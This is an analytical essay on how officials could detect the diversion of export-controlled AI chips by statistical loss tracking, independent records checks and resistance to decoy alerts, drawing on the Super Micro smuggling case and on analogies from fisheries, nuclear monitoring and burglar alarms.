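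That result depends on the Poisson assumption, which probably makes diversion look easier to detect than it is, because failures often share a cause, such as a bad batch or a cooling fault. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) reports that Titan's 18,688 GPUs went through three rounds of rework, two to fix their mechanical assembly and one to fix their circuit boards. Zhu and colleagues found that memory errors came in bursts. On Delta, about 71% of days had no correctable errors, while one day had 112,656.

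Clustered failures make the yearly total less predictable. If the total's variance were three times the Poisson value, a threshold of 56 would produce false alarms about 16% of the time. Officials would have to raise the threshold to about 64 to bring the false alarm rate back to 5%, and would then catch a diversion of 20 chips only about half the time.

The calculation also assumes that the smuggler doesn't know how many genuine failures there will be, but an operator sees its own failures as they happen. Suppose 45 losses are normal and the operator has only 30. It could divert 15 chips and still report a normal number of losses. If it knew that the threshold for an investigation was 56, it could divert 26 without triggering one. This unused allowance is called slack.

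A total as low as 30 would happen by luck in only about 1% of years, but an operator with better cooling or newer chips than average could have one that low every year. Even an average operator could divert about 11 chips a year without ever pushing a total over 56, if it waited to see the year's failures before deciding how many to take. An operator with fewer than 56 failures therefore doesn't need to cancel any genuine false alarms, because it can divert chips until the total reaches 56.

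Officials could leave less room for hidden diversion by comparing each operator's losses with its own past losses instead of an industry average. But if an operator has diverted chips from the start, its past losses would already include diverted chips.

Officials can also check whether the chips showed signs of trouble before they failed. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, tested software that predicts GPU faults from readings such as temperature and power use. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software gave a warning in the 48 hours before 80% of overheating faults, but before only 42% of memory faults in which a GPU could not replace a bad row of memory with a spare. One such memory fault without a warning is therefore weak evidence of diversion. If an operator reported 15 of them and none had a warning, the chance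 of that happening with genuine failures would be about 1 in 4,000, assuming the software misses faults independently and performs equally well at that site. This check works only if officials can trust the readings, which the operator supplies.

### Adding up losses over time

Officials who look only at yearly totals may wait months to notice a diversion. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which nuclear accountants also use, keeps a running score instead. It is one version of the "running total that resets" from the earlier comparison of detectors.

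A fleet of 10,000 chips with 45 losses a year loses an average of 3.75 a month. With about 20 extra losses a year, the average would rise to about 5.4. To detect that increase, officials choose a monthly allowance between the two averages, say 4.5. Each month they add the new losses to a running score and subtract the allowance. If the score falls below zero, they reset it to zero so that months with few losses can't offset later increases. They investigate if the score exceeds a threshold, here 10. The losses below are invented.

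| Month | Losses | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 + 6 − 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 + 3 − 4.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 + 7 − 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 + 5 − 4.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 3 + 8 − 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 6 | 6.5 + 6 − 4.5 | 8 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 + 7 − 4.5 | 10.5: investigate |

No single month looks alarming. The worst had 8 losses, and a lawful fleet would have at least that many in about one month out of 26.

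By a standard approximation, this test would produce a false alarm about once in 20 years, much like the yearly threshold of 56. It is much better at catching abrupt diversion. If 20 chips vanish in one month, the score rises by at least 15.5 and officials investigate at once. If a smuggler takes a steady 20 chips a year, the test takes nearly a year on average to detect it, by which time about 19 chips are gone. A smuggler who takes only 5 a year could continue for about seven years and collect about 35 chips. An investigation could still identify the chips taken earlier, since each has its own serial number, but by then they would have been in use for years.

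CUSUM also adds up any error in the baseline. Suppose officials expect 45 losses a year, but the fleet's true average is 54, or 20% higher. Losses then average 4.5 a month, exactly the allowance, and the test produces a false alarm about every three years. If the true average is 36, a smuggler can divert 9 chips a year and only raise the total to the expected 45, so alarms will be no more frequent than officials expect.

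### Adding up losses across sites

Officials can also add up losses across sites. Suppose 100 sites have 10,000 chips each, and each site loses 10 more chips than expected. No single site stands out, because 10 extra losses are about 1.5 standard deviations above normal. Together, the sites would normally lose 4,500 chips, with a standard deviation of √4,500, or about 67. The 1,000 extra losses are therefore about 15 standard deviations above normal, which is far too many to attribute to chance.

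That assumes officials know the correct baseline is 45. If it could be wrong by 20% at every site, the expected total could be wrong by 900. Combining this with the ordinary variation gives a standard deviation of √(67² + 900²), or about 902, so the same 1,000 extra losses are only 1.1 standard deviations above normal. Adding sites doesn't help, because an error in the shared baseline grows in proportion to the number of chips, like the error of a plutonium gauge that always reads high.

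The present baseline is even less certain, because the Delta estimate rests on only 6 replacements and has a standard error of about 41%. Reducing the error to 20% would take about 25 replacements, and reducing it to 5% would take 400, or roughly 90,000 chip-years of data. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, so a year of its records might be enough if they distinguish permanent failures from chips that stopped reporting for other reasons. With a 5% error, the 1,000 extra losses would again stand out, at 4.3 standard deviations.

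More data would not remove real differences between sites, such as climate or chip age. It also wouldn't help if diversion were already common when officials measured the baseline. If every site had always diverted 10 chips a year, the industry average would be 55 and no site would look unusual. Officials need some data from sites where they have checked that the missing chips failed.

Combining sites also works poorly against a smuggler who uses only one of them. Ten extra losses would not stand out in a total of 4,500, so officials have to examine each site separately. With a 5% false-alarm rate at each site, 100 sites would produce about five false alarms a year. To cut that to about one every 20 years, officials would have to raise each site's threshold from 56 to 68 losses. They would then catch a diversion of 20 chips only 29% of the time, down from 90%.

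### Larger cover than broken chips

Permanent failures offer too little cover for smuggling on a large scale. The alleged Super Micro scheme involved whole servers, not single chips. A similar scheme that moved 2,000 servers with eight GPUs each would divert 16,000 chips. At a permanent failure rate of 0.45% a year, only a fleet of about 3.6 million chips would be expected to have that many failures in a year, and the smuggler could pass off all 16,000 as failures only if no other chips actually failed. Even if officials wrongly accepted the 9.1% interruption rate from Llama 3 as a rate of permanent loss, the smuggler would need a fleet of about 176,000 chips.

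Reporting all the chips in a diverted server as failed would also create a strange pattern. If each chip independently has a 0.45% chance of failing in a year, the eight chips in a server will practically never all fail in the same year. A fire or flood could destroy them together, but officials could ask to see the wreckage.

Temporary outages silence more chips at any moment. Cui and colleagues found that Delta's servers were available 99.3% to 99.4% of the time, so in a fleet of 10,000 chips, 60 to 70 would be silent at a typical moment. Most of these outages should be fairly short. Of three repairs the researchers describe, one took two minutes and the others took 19 and 23 hours. A one-day grace period would be long enough for all three repairs, but a diverted chip would still be silent afterward.

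Hardware faults cause only some of these silences. They account for 41% of the tickets in ByteDance's maintenance records, while software accounts for 46% and problems with the building or environment for 13%. Network failures also cut chips off. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba figures showing that 0.057% of the links between servers and switches fail each month. If each of 10,000 chips had its own link, about six a month would lose their connection. Alibaba connects each server to two switches so that it stays online if one fails. An operator with that design would find it harder to blame a long silence on a switch.

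Chips awaiting installation could provide much more cover, because they can stay silent for months even when nothing is wrong. The average number in storage equals the number that arrive per year multiplied by the average wait in years. If an operator buys 10,000 chips a year and takes three months to install them, about 2,500 are in storage at any time. That is more than 50 times the number that would fail permanently in a year in a fleet of 10,000. With the same wait, the operator would need to buy 64,000 chips a year to have 16,000 in storage, enough to match the 2,000-server scheme.

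The three-month wait is an assumption, and the real figure probably changes with the market. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) says data-center space was the main bottleneck for AI computing in 2025, but chip production had become the limit by early 2026. An operator with thousands of idle chips could therefore have blamed a lack of space more believably in 2025. Operators also keep chips in stock as spares. Cui and colleagues project that a large system would need about 5% extra capacity to keep its jobs running 99.9% of the time, or 500 chips for a fleet of 10,000. Spares in working servers can still answer pings, so only boxed spares would give an operator an excuse for chips that don't respond.

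Lawful moves between sites could also involve thousands of chips at once, but no operator appears to have published how often it makes them. BIS can't tell from its shipment records alone how many chips are in storage or how many moves take place. If operators had to report stored chips and transfers by serial number, officials could measure how many diverted chips storage and transfers could hide, and could ask to see specific chips when an explanation seemed doubtful.

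## Passing off diversion as an outage, a move or stored stock

An official who closes an alert has usually accepted someone's explanation for it. A false explanation works if it agrees with everything the official checks, and the official may not check much. In the best-documented example, the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the smugglers claimed that servers were in Southeast Asian warehouses when the servers had already gone to China.

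### The Super Micro case

The indictment, unsealed on March 19, 2026, charges Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for the firm's own use, and that a logistics company repacked the delivered servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. It also alleges that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia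 chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the indictment says Liaw had urged Company-1 to hurry its orders before new export restrictions were due to start on May 13.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

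Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's staff to conduct an audit in late 2024. For a stricter audit in August 2025, the group allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replica servers. Gerut reports that Sun expected the job to need about 100 people, with forklift operators and a shuttle bus. The audit found 2,107 units in three warehouses. Super Micro's compliance employee was allegedly being entertained elsewhere at Company-1's expense during the audit. Liaw placed new orders within days of the audit.

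In December 2025, BIS sent its own inspector. A recording from December 18, the day before the inspection, allegedly shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Sun then allegedly posed as an employee of Company-1's law firm and answered the inspector's questions under the name "Michael". The Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say what the inspector concluded.

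Its announcement also does not say what first made investigators suspicious, and it does not credit either company audit with exposing the replicas. The evidence it describes includes surveillance footage from the warehouse and messages between the defendants, which an ordinary stock count would not have uncovered.

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on October 8, 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12, which does not fit the docket. Sun admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). The March indictment did not include the obstruction count.

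Sun's guilty plea establishes that he took part in a conspiracy to divert servers, but it does not prove every detail of the indictment or bind the other two men. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on May 3, 2027, and Chang remains at large, so the claims about the friendly auditor, the false leases and Liaw's role are still allegations. Super Micro said in August that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). More may come out before or at a trial, because Sun's agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask.

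If the allegations are true, the story about stored servers lasted because the people telling it supplied the boxes, labels and leases that served as evidence for it and, in 2024, the auditor.

### Whose records count as evidence

A record helps an official only if an honest operator is more likely to have it than a smuggler is. Suppose a chip goes silent for a long time, its operator says it has died, and 1 in 50 long silences is a diversion. If honest operators can produce a repair ticket 95% of the time, and smugglers, who can write one themselves, can do so 90% of the time, seeing the ticket lowers the chance of diversion only from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 53.

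Suppose the official then asks the manufacturer whether it received the dead chip, and that it would have in 80% of honest cases but only 2% of diversions. If the manufacturer received the chip, the chance of diversion falls to about 1 in 2,000. If it didn't, the chance rises to 1 in 11, which may justify a visit. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why checking with an outside party can provide stronger evidence than a large amount of the operator's own paperwork.

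The table applies this test to four common harmless causes.

| Explanation | Records the operator controls | Records someone else holds | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip died | Repair ticket, error log | Manufacturer's return record | Examine the dead chip |
| The connection failed | Incident report, switch log | Network company's fault record, pings from nearby chips | See whether the same chips answer after the repair |
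| The chip moved | Transfer form, rack map | Carrier's tracking data | Get a fast signed reply from the new address |
| The chip is in storage | Stock list, photographs | Landlord's lease, power contract | Switch on randomly chosen servers |

### Dead chips

An honest operator whose accelerator fails under warranty will usually return it for a replacement. The supplier then has a record of both serial numbers, and the new chip should soon answer pings from the same site. An operator that reports dozens of dead chips, each worth tens of thousands of dollars, but claims no replacements should have to explain why.

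The supplier is not always independent, though. In the Super Micro case, the alleged insiders worked for the server builder, so officials would have had reason to check its return records against the chip designer's.

Warranties also run out, and some companies destroy failed hardware themselves to protect their data. Verified disposal would cover these cases by requiring the operator to hand over every chip it reports as dead to the manufacturer or an accredited recycler, who would examine the chip, destroy it and close its entry in the register. Officials would give much less weight to a destruction certificate from a recycler that the operator had chosen and paid.

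The workload looks manageable. At Delta's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would die each year, or fewer than two per working day. Some of the preparation would also serve the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose. Those requests need secure storage, standard intake procedures and staff who can recognize a replica. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, and requiring owners to use an established courier, which makes it harder to send a chip from somewhere it shouldn't be.

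Dead chips are harder to identify than working ones. A working chip can prove its identity with its secret key, but a chip that won't start may not be able to, so the examiner has to rely on markings that smugglers can transfer from one chip to another. The examiner can still confirm the model, check that the chip has really failed and look for signs of relabeling. Disposal rules don't help with chips that an operator says were stolen or burned to ash. Officials would have to count those separately and ask for a police report, an insurance claim or the remains.

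### Lost connections

Network faults usually affect chips in groups. When a switch fails, every chip that depends on it stops responding, while those in the next rack keep responding. The landmark server can record when each chip stopped responding and when it started again, so officials don't have to rely on the operator for those times.

In the Malaysian example, 31 of the 40 silent chips soon came back. The failed switch may explain why the other 9 went silent, but it can't explain why they stayed silent after the switch was working again. Officials could accept an outage as the explanation for a chip's silence only until neighboring chips come back, and then ask for a new one. Otherwise, a smuggler who had diverted the 9 chips could keep blaming a real outage for their silence.

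This rule requires officials to know which chips are neighbors. The operator supplies the rack maps, but officials can partly check them against past outages, because chips that have repeatedly gone silent together probably share equipment. If an operator blames one switch for an outage among chips that have never gone silent together before, officials should ask how that switch could have affected them all.

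When an entire site goes silent, officials have to look for evidence outside it. The network company can confirm a fault, and other customers on the same line should have lost service too. Electricity use can also help, because chips can still draw power without a network connection. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 16,000 busy ones would use about 11 megawatts before cooling. If that many had left the building, the power company's meter would show a large drop.

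The meter can't reveal a small diversion. Twenty chips out of 5,000 account for only 0.4% of the chips' power use, which ordinary changes in workload would hide. The meter also can't help when the operator blames a power cut, since demand would fall whether the chips were switched off or gone. The useful evidence then is the power company's record of the cut and replies from the same chips after power returns.

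### Moves between approved sites

A claim that chips have moved is unusually easy to test, because it implies where they will reappear and roughly when. If an operator says it has sent 200 chips from Malaysia to an approved site in Indonesia, all 200 should soon respond to a landmark server near the new site. Fast replies would be strong evidence that the chips had arrived, provided they came from the same 200 chips and not from others of the same model.

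If operators had to update the proposed chip register before moving chips, a transfer that an operator reported only after a failed ping would deserve more suspicion than one it had reported a week earlier.

The journey is the hardest part of a claimed move to check. A carrier's tracking data come from outside the operator's business, but they show only where a crate went, not what was in it. BIS may also have trouble getting records of shipments between two foreign countries. Avellar and Grunewald say a register that included such transfers would need cooperation from foreign companies and governments, which may not be possible everywhere.

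Officials can limit how many chips are at risk during a move by making the operator ship them in batches, with each batch leaving only after the previous one has answered pings at the new site. Suppose an operator wants to move 2,000 chips and each shipment takes ten days. If all the chips travel together, officials can't ping any of them for ten days. With batches of 200, at most 200 are out of contact at once, but the move takes 100 days, so the rule makes more sense for risky customers than for routine transfers.

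Pings can confirm which country the chips are in but not which building, so officials would need an inspection or video walkthrough to be sure the chips had reached the approved site.

### Stock awaiting installation

An operator can explain a long silence from thousands of chips by saying they are in storage, and if the chips are new, there are no earlier pings to compare the silence with. In a warehouse, an official mostly sees things the operator has arranged, such as boxes, labels and lists. There may well have been 2,107 objects with the right labels at the August 2025 audit, but the audit didn't establish whether they were working servers.

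Switching on some of the units would have shown whether they were genuine. If all 2,107 were replicas, testing any one of them would have exposed the scheme. If only some were replicas, the inspector would need a larger random sample. With one replica in every ten units, 29 tests would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. With only 20 replicas among the 2,107, it would take 292 tests to reach the same chance. The inspector has to choose which boxes to test, because a guide could steer the inspector to genuine units.

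A server that starts may still be the wrong one, so inspectors also need to verify its chips' identities cryptographically. Doing this in a warehouse takes some planning because a server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary socket supplies. Inspectors may need to take their sample to a nearby data center and watch it on the way.

Officials can also ask where the servers are supposed to go. At 10 kilowatts each, 2,107 servers would need about 21 megawatts, plus power for cooling. Few buildings have that much power to spare, and a company that has arranged it should have a contract with a landlord or a power supplier. The allegedly false leases are a reason to call the landlord as well as read the tenant's copy. Avellar and Grunewald point out that even an inspector without a list of serial numbers may notice that a building could not hold what a customer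 has bought.

The seller can ask the same question before shipping anything. BIS guidance treats an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs as a warning sign that the seller must investigate. According to Gerut, Company-1 was already Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in purchases. Its total purchases eventually reached $2.5 billion. A growing cloud company might buy that much, but it would also open data centers and start running the machines.

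A tracking system could count the chips that are in transit, in storage or missing without relying on the operator's stock list. The count is the number of chips the supplier has shipped to a customer minus the number that have ever answered a ping from the landmark server. Pings can't find a chip in a crate, but they can show that a customer's older purchases have never come online while it keeps ordering more. If every server had needed to answer a first ping, Company-1's unexplained backlog would have grown with every diverted shipment.

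Legitimate projects also run late, so a backlog alone doesn't prove diversion. An official could ask for the planned installation date and check the reason for a delay with the builder or power company. The official could then allow more time if they confirm the reason, or visit the customer if the customer keeps changing it.

Nuclear inspectors have equipment that could help monitor stored stock. Avellar and Grunewald describe a system that combines cameras with laser scanners to form an invisible boundary around guarded items and detect anyone moving them. Inspectors could use it to confirm that nothing had left a stack of crates since their last visit. They would have to test a sample before turning it on, because the system can't detect whether the crates hold real servers.

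Inspectors can also focus too narrowly on what an operator chooses to show them. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to consider more kinds of information about each country. Inspectors checking a chip buyer would similarly look at its orders, buildings, electricity use and customers together, because a replica server on a shelf can't serve paying users.

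### Ships that stop transmitting

Fishing vessels provide data on distinguishing deliberate silence from technical failure. Many ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a radio that regularly broadcasts their identity and position. Satellites miss some of these messages, especially in crowded waters where signals interfere with one another. Crews can also switch the radio off, sometimes to hide illegal fishing.

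Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, looked for gaps that poor reception was unlikely to explain. They considered gaps of at least 12 hours that began more than 50 nautical miles from shore, in places where satellite reception was normally good. From 2017 to 2019 they found more than 55,000 suspected cases of deliberate switching off. These hid up to 6% of the fishing fleet's activity, or more than 4.9 million hours.

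The gaps clustered where crews had a reason to hide. Switching off was common near the edges of countries' exclusive fishing zones, particularly disputed ones, and in areas where ships transfer their catch to other vessels. Ordinary radio faults would be unlikely to follow a maritime border. But some crews seemed to be hiding good fishing grounds from competitors or hiding from pirates, so a deliberate gap was not proof of a crime.

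It was hard for ships to imitate a technical gap because the researchers could estimate how good reception should have been at that place. A captain's claim that the satellite missed his signal is not very convincing if it was receiving every other ship nearby. Officials can similarly compare a silent chip with its neighbors in a data center. They could also check whether unexplained silences cluster where there is more motive to smuggle, such as in the weeks before a new export rule or among the chip models that fetch the highest prices in China.

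To avoid false accusations, the method leaves out short gaps, coastal waters and areas with bad reception, so it would not count a crew that turns off its radio in those cases. Chip officials would face the same problem at sites with unreliable power or networks, where missed pings are normal. Better pings can't do much about that, so those sites need a different kind of check.

Satellite radar can detect a ship whatever its crew does with the radio, but no remote sensor can yet do the same for a chip in a crate. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared satellite images with AIS records and found that public tracking systems missed about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels. Many of those vessels had no legal duty to broadcast, so the figure doesn't measure cheating, but it shows how much a tracking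 system can miss when it relies on ships choosing to transmit.

### Nuclear tests hidden in earthquakes

Arms-control experts have long debated whether a country could hide an underground nuclear test in an earthquake. Both send waves through the ground that monitoring stations around the world can detect. In theory, a country could wait for an earthquake and set off its bomb while the stations were still recording the shaking.

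Waiting for the right earthquake is a serious obstacle to hiding an underground explosion. The earthquake has to be close and strong enough to cover the explosion, and the bomb must already be in place. If four suitable earthquakes happen each year and each provides 100 seconds of cover, a country has less than seven minutes a year to act, and it has to recognize each opportunity within seconds.

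An earthquake also usually produces stronger side-to-side shaking, relative to its initial pressure wave, than an explosion does. This is because an earthquake slides two blocks of rock past each other, while an explosion pushes rock outward in all directions. The test and the earthquake happen in different places, so their waves overlap by different amounts at different stations, and a signal hidden at one station may be clear at another. A test may also leak radioactive gases that no earthquake would produce.

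Recent work suggests that an earthquake can hide a small underground explosion from a good detector that relies on seismic waves alone, if the timing is right. In 2025, Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied a detector that could identify a buried explosion equivalent to 1.7 tons of TNT 97% of the time. The success rate fell to 37% when an earthquake occurred within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometers of the explosion. The result does not mean that a country could hide a large test in the same way, because this explosion was less than a five-hundredth of a kiloton.

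Timing is easier for a smuggler than for someone hiding a nuclear test. An operator learns about its own outages at once, and they can last for hours, so it doesn't have to act within 100 seconds. But a diverted chip needs an explanation at every later check, whereas a nuclear test needs cover only while its waves are passing.

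## Flooding investigators with decoy alerts

Smugglers can deliberately trigger decoy alerts on chips that haven't moved, making officials less likely to examine the alert from a diverted chip. If an official does examine it, a false explanation protects the chip.

False alarms can use up investigators' time even when no smuggler causes them. In computer security, people who see too many false alarms start to miss real attacks, a problem called alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security center where only about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack. Tired analysts suppress whole types of alert, which leaves gaps for attackers. Sudden surges do the most harm, according to *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026),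 which tries to forecast them so that managers can add staff in time. Forecasts based on past alerts are less likely to help against someone who can start a surge at will.

A smuggler could also wait for a real mass outage. Suppose a damaged cable cuts off 20,000 chips across a region, and someone ships 20 of them abroad during the repairs. The smuggler didn't cause the outage, so investigators won't find any sabotage. But the smuggler can't choose the date, and the outage stops hiding the missing chips once the cable is repaired. Suppose all but 80 of the lawful chips answer pings the next day. Officials who waited for the repair gave the smuggler a few days' head start, but they now have only 100 silent chips to investigate, including the smuggler's 20. Decoys take more effort to arrange, but the smuggler decides when they start and how long they last.

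### False burglar alarms

Burglars have long used decoys. *Burglars Foil Alarm Systems* (Schneier, 2006) describes thieves who cut a closed store's phone lines, waited while police answered the alarm and found nothing wrong, and broke in after the police left. *Using False Alarms to Disable Security* (Schneier, 2012) recounts a case in which robbers set off an art gallery's alarm several times without going in. The guards found no disturbance and disabled at least one alarm, and the robbers then entered through a balcony door.

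These burglars triggered the alarm on the building they meant to rob. Smugglers could similarly make the chips they plan to divert fail and recover repeatedly until officials stop responding, and then divert them. Officials can guard against this by investigating any silence that lasts longer than a chip's earlier ones, even if those were harmless.

Some police forces now require someone to verify an alarm before they respond. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Summary of Responses to False Burglar Alarms* lists visual verification by alarm companies first among effective responses. Salt Lake City made alarm companies and users register, and stopped sending police until the security company had confirmed that a call was real. Governing reported that annual false alarms there fell from roughly 10,000 in 1998 to under 500 in 2011. A grace period for chip operators works similarly,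 because the operator deals with most failures before they reach officials. But the operator may be the smuggler, whereas an alarm company has little reason to help a burglar.

### Fake attacks on computer networks

Around 2000, programmers built tools that could produce false alerts in bulk. Their main target was Snort, a free program that raises an alert when network traffic matches a known attack pattern, called a signature. *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS* (Patton, Yurcik and Doss, 2001) describes a tool that could set off almost all of Snort's several hundred signatures. Another tool, Stick, produced 450 fake attacks in two seconds from random addresses, so an administrator could not stop them by blocking one sender.

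Patton and colleagues foresaw other uses for false alarms besides hiding a real attack. An intruder could make an innocent party look like the attacker, discredit the detector's records as evidence, or repeat a harmless pattern until administrators filtered it out. Fake attacks could also corrupt the data from which some detectors learn what is normal. A chip operator could similarly let its chips go silent often in the first year of tracking, so that frequent silences in the second year look normal.

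Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) tested such decoys in *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator*. They turned 949 Snort signatures into fake attacks and ran the set 100 times, and Snort raised the correct alert every time. They then switched on a feature that ignores certain packets unless they belong to an established connection. This stopped alerts from all 739 decoys that used TCP, a protocol in which two computers first agree to connect. The other 210 used protocols without that step and still raised alerts.

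A commercial detector, Net Prowler, raised alerts for only about 11% of the same decoys, but it missed five of the seven real attacks the researchers tried. It raised no alert for many decoys because it didn't check for the attacks they imitated. A chip-tracking system that produces few alerts during a test flood could seem resistant to decoys but have the same weakness, so testers should include some simulated diversions among the decoys.

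### How decoys change the odds

Suppose officials can investigate 50 alerts a month and choose them at random. Each month they have 505 alerts: 500 new false alarms and the same 5 diversions. Each alert has a 50 in 505 chance of being investigated, or 9.9%. If a smuggler adds 500 decoys, the chance falls to 50 in 1,005, or 5.0%.

A diverted chip stays missing, so its alert goes back into the draw every month. If officials have a chance p of examining the alert each month, the chance that they examine it at least once in 12 months is 1 − (1 − p)¹². The table assumes that an investigation always exposes a diversion.

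| Decoys | A given diversion examined within a year | At least one of the five examined within a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 99.8% |
| 500 in one month only | 70% | 99.8% |
| 500 every month | 46% | 95% |

A single burst of decoys achieves almost nothing, because the diverted chips are still missing when it ends. Even a year-long flood helps mainly if the five diversions are unrelated. If one smuggler carried out all five and officials can trace the rest from the first, the smuggler still has only about a 5% chance of getting through the year undetected. To raise that to 50%, the smuggler would need about 3,850 decoys every month.

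### Ranking and grouping the alerts

Instead of choosing at random, officials could start with the chips that have been silent longest. Suppose one false alarm in ten is still open after a month and one in a hundred after two. Only about 6 false alarms and the 5 diversions would then be more than two months old, so officials could examine all 11. To add decoys to this group, the smuggler would have to keep the decoy chips silent for months too.

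In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate ranking on eight sets of computer security alerts. This ranking gives an alert a higher score if, for example, several different kinds of alert occur on the same machine within an hour. In the set with the lowest share of real attacks, 44 alerts were true and 9,142 were false. The top 10% of the ranking contained 43 of the 44 true alerts, compared with about 29 when the researchers ranked by severity alone.

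Uetz and colleagues accept that an attacker could distract analysts with unrelated high-risk alerts, but argue that this would work equally well without ranking. In the queue model, however, ranking can make decoys more effective. With random selection, 50 decoys would lower each diversion's monthly chance of being investigated only from 9.9% to 9.0%. With a fixed ranking, 50 decoys that scored higher than the diversions would take up all 50 investigations. High-scoring decoys are harder to make, but the smuggler needs far fewer of them than under random selection.

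Grouping alerts by owner counters a flood more directly. Suppose the 505 alerts come from 100 owners, and officials investigate 10 owners a month instead of 50 separate alerts. Each owner then has a 10% chance of being investigated. If one more owner produces 500 decoys, there are 101 owners and the chance falls only to 9.9%.

Investigators still have to check the chips within each group. If one company has 500 decoys and 5 diverted chips, and an investigator checks 50 of the 505 at random, the chance of picking at least one diverted chip is only 41%. The investigator can do better by asking the operator to bring the chips back online. Only the decoys can answer a ping from their registered site, so officials should close the case only for the chips that answer.

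### When people or software cannot keep up

The queue model assumes that officials complete 50 investigations however many alerts arrive. A flood could also make each investigation worse. *RADAMS* (2021) points out that the early decoy tools tested weaknesses in detectors, and turns to the effect on the people who read the alerts. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, model an operator who needs a certain amount of time to judge an alert correctly and loses concentration when another one appears. Software can help by highlighting only every mth alert and keeping the others out of sight. If x alerts arrive on average in the time that a proper inspection needs, and they arrive at random, the chance of finishing one is

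e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(m−1)/(m−1)!)

Suppose an inspection takes two hours and alerts arrive at random, about one per hour. An operator who drops the current inspection for every new alert finishes about 14 inspections in 100 hours. If decoys double the number of alerts, that falls to about 4. An operator who sees only every third alert finishes about 23 in 100 hours, and one who sees only every sixth after the alerts double finishes about 26. In Huang and Zhu's simulations, too, the risk was lowest when the operator deliberately ignored some alerts. The model suits a control room better than an export-control office, where officials can finish a case before turning to new alerts. They would lose that freedom if managers judged them by how quickly they opened each alert.

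AI could read every alert, but it may also close genuine ones. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), an AI model closed about 90% of false computer security alerts, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about 3. It also left 12 to 17 of 39 detected attacks with no open alert. The researchers then let the model close an alert only if it was highly confident and did not rate the risk as high. For one version of the model, this kept alerts open for 6 of the 17 attacks it had previously missed, but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

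If the model performed equally well on the chip queue without the added rule, it would cut 1,000 false alarms and decoys to about 100, and officials would almost certainly examine every remaining diversion within a year. But diversions the model had closed might never return to the queue, since a repeat run under fixed settings gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts. Overall, a given diversion would have a 56% to 69% chance of being examined within a year, which is better than the 46% with decoys and no AI but slightly worse than the 71% with neither decoys nor AI. These error rates may not carry over to chips, and Ndichu and colleagues found that few studies test triage software against an attacker who adapts to it.

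### Banks that cry wolf

Honest companies can also flood investigators with alerts if the rules reward them for reporting too much. Banks in the United States must report payments that might be money laundering. They risk a fine if they fail to report a payment that later proves criminal, but not if they report a harmless one. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how banks respond as the fines grow. When fines are small, banks don't bother to monitor payments. When fines are moderate, they monitor payments and report the suspicious ones. When fines are too high, they report everything, and the reports no longer help investigators decide where to look.

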